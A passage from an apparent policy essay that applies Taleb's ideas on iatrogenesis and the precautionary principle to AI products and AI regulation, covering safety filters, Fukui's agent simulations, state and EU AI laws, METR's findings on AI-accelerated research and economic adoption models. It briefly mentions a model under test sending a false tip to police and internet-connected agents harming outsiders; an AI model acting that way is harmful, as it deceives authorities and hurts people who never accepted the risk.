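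The filters hindered the defenders during a real attack, but nobody knows how many other attacks they had prevented. Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures". The companies also chose the filters themselves. A company can adjust its filter after a complaint, whereas a legal requirement would probably take longer to change. The case is a stronger argument against restricting open-weight models. If a law had kept GLM-5.2 off the market, the team would not have had the tool it fell back on, although attackers can use such models too.

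*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports on 1,584 simulations of AI agents interacting in groups. In some cases, safety instructions seem to have caused the harm they were meant to prevent. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had seen patients learn to express remorse without changing their behaviour, and suspected that AI systems might do something similar. He takes the word "iatrogenesis" from Illich and applies all three of Illich's levels of it to AI safety.

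The first 150 simulations used groups of ten agents and varied how many of them had instructions to behave safely and ethically. Fukui scored each group on an index of unhealthy group behaviour, or "collective pathology". A larger share of instructed agents lowered the score by 1.84 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.77 in Japanese. A further 1,174 simulations covered 16 languages. The instructions worked as intended in eight languages and had no effect or made matters worse in the other eight. In 180 more simulations, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling some agents to think as individuals, but those agents became the main source of it. The last 80 simulations compared three families of models. The improvement in English appeared in all three, but the worsening in Japanese depended on the model.

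These experiments tested instructions in a prompt, not the training that shapes a model's behaviour before release, so they provide little evidence about whether safety training backfires. The groups were simulated and nobody came to harm. The split between languages is also less alarming than it looks, because a treatment that does nothing is disappointing but not iatrogenic. Fukui's most useful result is that a safeguard that worked well in English could fail in another language.

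### One rule for everyone

A lawmaker who had tested those instructions only in English might have required them everywhere. An error in a uniform rule affects everyone the rule covers, much as the shared AI tool in the earlier example failed at a hundred hospitals at once. If harm grows disproportionately with the scale of an error, one bad rule for a continent is worse than several bad rules that fail at different times.

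Errors in a uniform rule are also harder to detect. Researchers could estimate the effect of Italy's block by comparing it with France and Spain, which had no block, but the GDPR's worldwide reach left them little to compare. This supports trying rules in one place first, as Colorado and other American states are doing, rather than having no rules.

Businesses often want the opposite, because following many different rules is expensive. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urges Colorado to bring its AI rules closer to those of other states and the federal government.

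### How hard are rules to undo?

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026). The new law is narrower and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law.

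Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses. The complaint comes close to a charge of naive interventionism, because it concerns what the state failed to examine before acting. But an analysis of business costs alone would not settle the matter, since it would leave out the people the rules protect from bad automated decisions.

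The EU has delayed parts of its AI Act rather than repealing them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the law already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU moved the main deadline for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the core duties for those systems unchanged. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on schedule in August 2026. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the revision eases the duties of smaller organisations but adds restrictions on harmful uses such as sexual deepfakes made without consent.

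Colorado's repeal is good evidence that lawmakers can undo an AI rule, at least before anyone has had to obey it. The European delay is weaker evidence. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. A postponed duty is still law, and a company planning a product for 2028 has to allow for it.

Some rules already in force have been reversed, while others have lasted. Italy lifted its block on ChatGPT within a month, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The United States once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that court rulings and executive action eventually removed those restrictions, and that encryption became the basis of online banking. But they also trace the growth of the FBI's surveillance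 powers to terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite, and those powers remained after the dynamite scare ended. A rule is probably easier to undo when people can name what they lost, as Italian programmers could with ChatGPT, than when it prevented a product from being built at all.

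## Whether the critique can tell the two apart

Taleb tells people to distrust interventions, so what his advice implies for AI depends on the baseline, the state of affairs that a critic counts as "no intervention". Deployment needs defending if the baseline is a world without AI, whereas regulation needs defending if the baseline is the current market. For example, when Italy blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, the product was four months old. A critic who treats March 2023 as normal will call the block an intervention and count what programmers lost, while one who treats November 2022 as normal will call the release the intervention and the block a return to how things were.

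Doctors rarely have this problem, because the patient's body was there before the treatment, and people have long recovered from sore throats on their own. For AI, the historical record favours neither side. Societies managed without advanced AI for all of history, and companies sold software for decades without special AI laws. No society has lived with advanced AI for long, whether under strict rules or none.

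### Counting the harm on both sides

Predictions of hidden harm are also easy to make. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state had all argued that the reform would achieve the opposite of its aim, an argument he called the perversity thesis. He accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought this happened much less often than their opponents claimed. He also criticised reformers for habitually arguing that disaster will follow unless society acts at once.

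Someone who knows little about an AI law or product can still predict that it will backfire. The prediction becomes useful when it specifies a mechanism that researchers can look for, as they did with the Polish endoscopists.

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener applied the medical term "iatrogenic" to regulation well before Taleb. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), he argued that regulators, like doctors, can create new risks while treating old ones. Early airbags, for example, saved adults in crashes but killed some small children. Wiener wanted governments to compare the risk they reduce with the risks they create, and to look for measures that reduce both, such as putting children in the back seat. He did not conclude that governments should regulate less.

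If people compare whole outcomes in this way, the baseline drops out. Let A be the value of what happens if a company releases a product, B the value of what happens if a regulator stops it, and N the value of any baseline at all. Then

(A − N) − (B − N) = A − B

and the choice of N makes no difference. But A and B are often unknown, and then somebody has to bear the burden of proof. The baseline comes back at that point, because each side wants the other to produce the evidence.

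### The test of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb and four co-authors, including the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam, propose assigning that burden according to how a harm would behave rather than who is intervening. If an action might cause severe harm to the public at large, and scientists are not nearly certain that it is safe, whoever proposes it must show that it is. For all other risks, people can weigh costs and benefits as usual. Taleb and his co-authors call the principle "non-naive" because it covers only a narrow class of dangers.

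A harm falls into that class only if it is systemic rather than local. Taleb and his co-authors think that a few nuclear reactors pose a local risk, but that genetically modified crops pose a systemic one because they can breed with wild plants.

The harm must also have fat tails, meaning that one extreme event can outweigh all the ordinary ones together. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined, while body weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Connections between the parts of a system can turn thin tails into fat ones, as when the hundred hospitals in the earlier example all adopted the same AI tool. Past data then make the system look safer than it is. Before the crash of 2008, two decades of calm hid how far one bank's failure could spread.

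Finally, the loss must be ruin, from which there is no recovery. A gambler who has lost half his money can play on and perhaps win it back, but one who has lost everything is out of the game. Small risks of ruin therefore add up. If each gamble carries a probability p of ruin, and the gambles are independent, the probability of ruin after n of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of ruin p is 1 in 10,000 per gamble, a single gamble is almost safe. The probability of ruin rises to about 10% after a thousand gambles, about 63% after ten thousand, and more than 99% after fifty thousand.

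The formula assumes the risk is the same each time. If people learned enough from each gamble to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000. With AI the risk could rise or fall, since developers learn from each generation of models but also make the next one more capable.

*The Precautionary Principle* also contains a warning for regulators. People who mistake a local harm for ruin tend to overreact, "like undergoing dangerous surgery to remove a benign growth". Even when the threat of ruin is real, a new intervention may create systemic risks of its own. Taleb and his co-authors prefer to build barriers that stop shocks from spreading, or to remove whatever feeds the threat, which they call via negativa. By this test, it is reckless to deploy AI that risks ruin and naive to regulate heavily against a local harm, regardless of whether the deployment or the regulation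 came first.

### Infinite losses and the cost of waiting

The co-authors go further and treat ruin as an infinite loss because it is permanent. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still infinite, so no finite benefit could justify the risk.

If ruin has infinite cost, the argument counts against banning new AI as well as deploying it. A ban might, with some tiny probability, prevent a discovery that would have stopped a pandemic from ending civilisation. The expected cost of the ban would then be infinite too, and comparing expected costs could not rank the two options. Taleb and his co-authors dismiss some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That is a good answer to worries about ordinary actions, such as scratching one's nose and causing a hurricane, but it does not cover new machines or new laws.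 A better rule would be to choose the option with the lower total probability of ruin, but that would require estimating probabilities, which the appeal to infinity was meant to avoid.

The paper is also too quick to dismiss the harm of not acting. Supporters of genetically modified crops say they could reduce hunger. The co-authors call this a "red herring" and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. They argue that bad policy causes hunger, and that vitamin fortification could replace "golden rice", a crop modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A. They may be right, but it would take evidence to show that the alternatives would work well enough. If the alternatives fall short, people suffer in the meantime. Someone convinced that the crops threaten ruin could accept that suffering as the lesser evil, but could not reasonably ignore it.

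Taleb doesn't always favour waiting. In January 2020 he and Bar-Yam wrote a memo calling for early action against the coronavirus, whose spread made inaction riskier than acting.

### What Taleb says about AI

In *Meditations on Extremistan*, an interview from about 2024, the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Taleb whether the principle applies to AI. Taleb saw no case for applying it. He said robots could not climb stairs, people can switch a computer off, and a program has no effect on the world outside the machine. He also distinguished research from release. He objects to putting genetically modified organisms into nature but not to studying them, and he said one cannot constrain research in advance. When Walker asked what should happen if AI became able to automate AI research, Taleb replied, "Let's worry about it. Then you put constraints."

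Taleb's reasons were already weak and have since become weaker. Robots had been climbing stairs for years, and the false tip that reached the Philadelphia police shows that a model's actions can have effects outside the computer. The tip also came from a test, so research is harder to separate from release for AI than for plants in a greenhouse. But his condition for adding constraints is useful because people can check whether AI has met it.

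The most relevant evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions properly.

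AI that speeds up researchers has not necessarily replaced them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best model achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one technique, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, and notes that agents do make progress where success is easy to verify. That would explain both results, since METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers.

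AI has therefore not met Taleb's condition if "automate" means doing research without people, but it arguably has if a large acceleration is enough. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of the second kind, which requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

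Waiting for the event fits badly with Taleb's principle that evidence of ruin comes too late to be of use. He could reply that automated research would be a warning rather than the ruin itself. That reply works only if people notice the warning quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. At twice the old pace, a company makes almost eight months' progress in that time.

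### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists disagree about whether waiting teaches people anything. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be harmful. If disaster strikes, some industries that have switched cannot switch back. An industry should therefore adopt the technology only when

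immediate gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η is the probability that the industry is stuck with the technology, and L is what a stuck industry would lose over all future years.

Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so μ falls. In their example, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, and their formula gives a μ of about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. If the new technology's output grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, it is best to adopt it fully over about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, the best adoption period is almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

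The exact dates aren't very reliable, because they depend on guesses such as a 50% chance of being stuck. The result about growth also reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. A more robust result is that companies adopt the technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage, which is Taleb's point about skin in the game.

In that model, people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only use reveals harm, and that wider use reveals it sooner. This difference can reverse the advice.

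Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 26% chance of also doing harm of 4. Without any learning the expected value is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so society should not adopt it. Now suppose that full use for one period shows for certain whether AI is harmful, and that the next period counts for 90% as much. If people can abandon a harmful AI, the value of adopting it everywhere is

−0.04 + 0.9 × 0.74 × 1 ≈ 0.63

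because they lose a little at first and then keep AI only if it is safe. If they cannot abandon it, the value is −0.08, because the knowledge arrives too late to use. Even then, adopting it in half the economy is worth about 0.12, since a trial on that scale reveals the harm half the time and leaves society stuck with less of it.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans points out that drugs and building materials can be tested in a laboratory, but laboratory tests are less able to predict how pupils or social media users will change their behaviour. The endoscopists' apparent loss of skill is a harm of the second kind. But the Swedish mammography trial shows that people can learn from a product's use without everyone using it. Gans seems to agree, since *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments rather than a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early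 use may teach people something, and leave the question for later work.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know how or what a developer is learning. They propose leaving research untaxed up to a hard limit. This is consistent with Taleb's support for tinkering and his exception for limits on size, but someone still has to choose the limit.

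Neither adoption model covers ruin, because both assume that society survives the disaster with finite losses. If the first sign of harm is a disaster that leaves no survivors, society can't learn from it.

### Four cases

Taleb's ideas supply four tests that apply equally to a product and a law: whether its harm spreads, whether people can undo it, how severe a problem it addresses, and who bears the harm.

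| Case | Does the harm spread? | Can people undo it? | How severe is the problem? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided mammogram reading | Little, unless many hospitals share a faulty tool | Yes, if radiologists keep their skills | Mild for most, since most women screened are healthy | Patients, who also benefit |
| AI agents with live internet access | Yes, through connected systems | Often not | Seldom an emergency | Mostly outsiders |
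| New York's 72-hour incident reports | Little | Yes, by repeal | Disputed | Large AI developers |
| A ban on training larger models | Yes, if many countries join | The law can be repealed, but lost time cannot be recovered | Disputed | Everyone who would have benefited |

The tests clearly support using AI to read mammograms. The harms are mostly local and reversible, so they can be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way. Taleb's severity rule requires strong evidence for interventions on healthy people, and the Swedish trial provides it. Hospitals should still check that radiologists can read mammograms unaided. A regulator who blocked this kind of screening today without counting the cancers that would then go undetected would be intervening naively.

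The tests also weigh fairly clearly against giving agents unrestricted access to the internet. An agent with that access can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and a break-in or a leak of private data may be impossible to reverse. Few tasks are urgent enough to justify that risk without good evidence of safety. Cutting off access is the kind of barrier that Taleb and his co-authors recommend, and a company can restore access later. The tests do not show how much access is safe, since reading a web page and submitting a form carry different risks. They also do not show whether a company or a legislature should decide.

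New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Even if the reporting duty proves useless, the harm is mostly paperwork for companies that can afford it, and the state can repeal the law. Taleb's critique therefore gives little reason to call it dangerous. The duty may still do no good, because companies can report only what they have noticed, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip.

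The tests give no clear answer on the ban, because Taleb's ideas support both sides. In 2023 an open letter, which Gans quotes, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Taleb's exception for limits on size and his preference for removing whatever feeds a threat support such a ban, but his objection to constraining research in advance counts against it. Enforcement would also need inspectors and licences, which add to the system rather than take away from it. Removal can also be disastrous. Walker's interview includes Taleb's example of Mao's campaign to kill China's sparrows, which let insects multiply and contributed to a famine.

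Taleb's critique cannot determine the probability that larger models lead to ruin, which is the decisive fact. If that probability is negligible, a ban delays useful products for many people and protects nobody. Otherwise, the burden of proof falls on the developers. Even then, a six-month pause reduces the danger only if researchers can learn enough from the models they already have.
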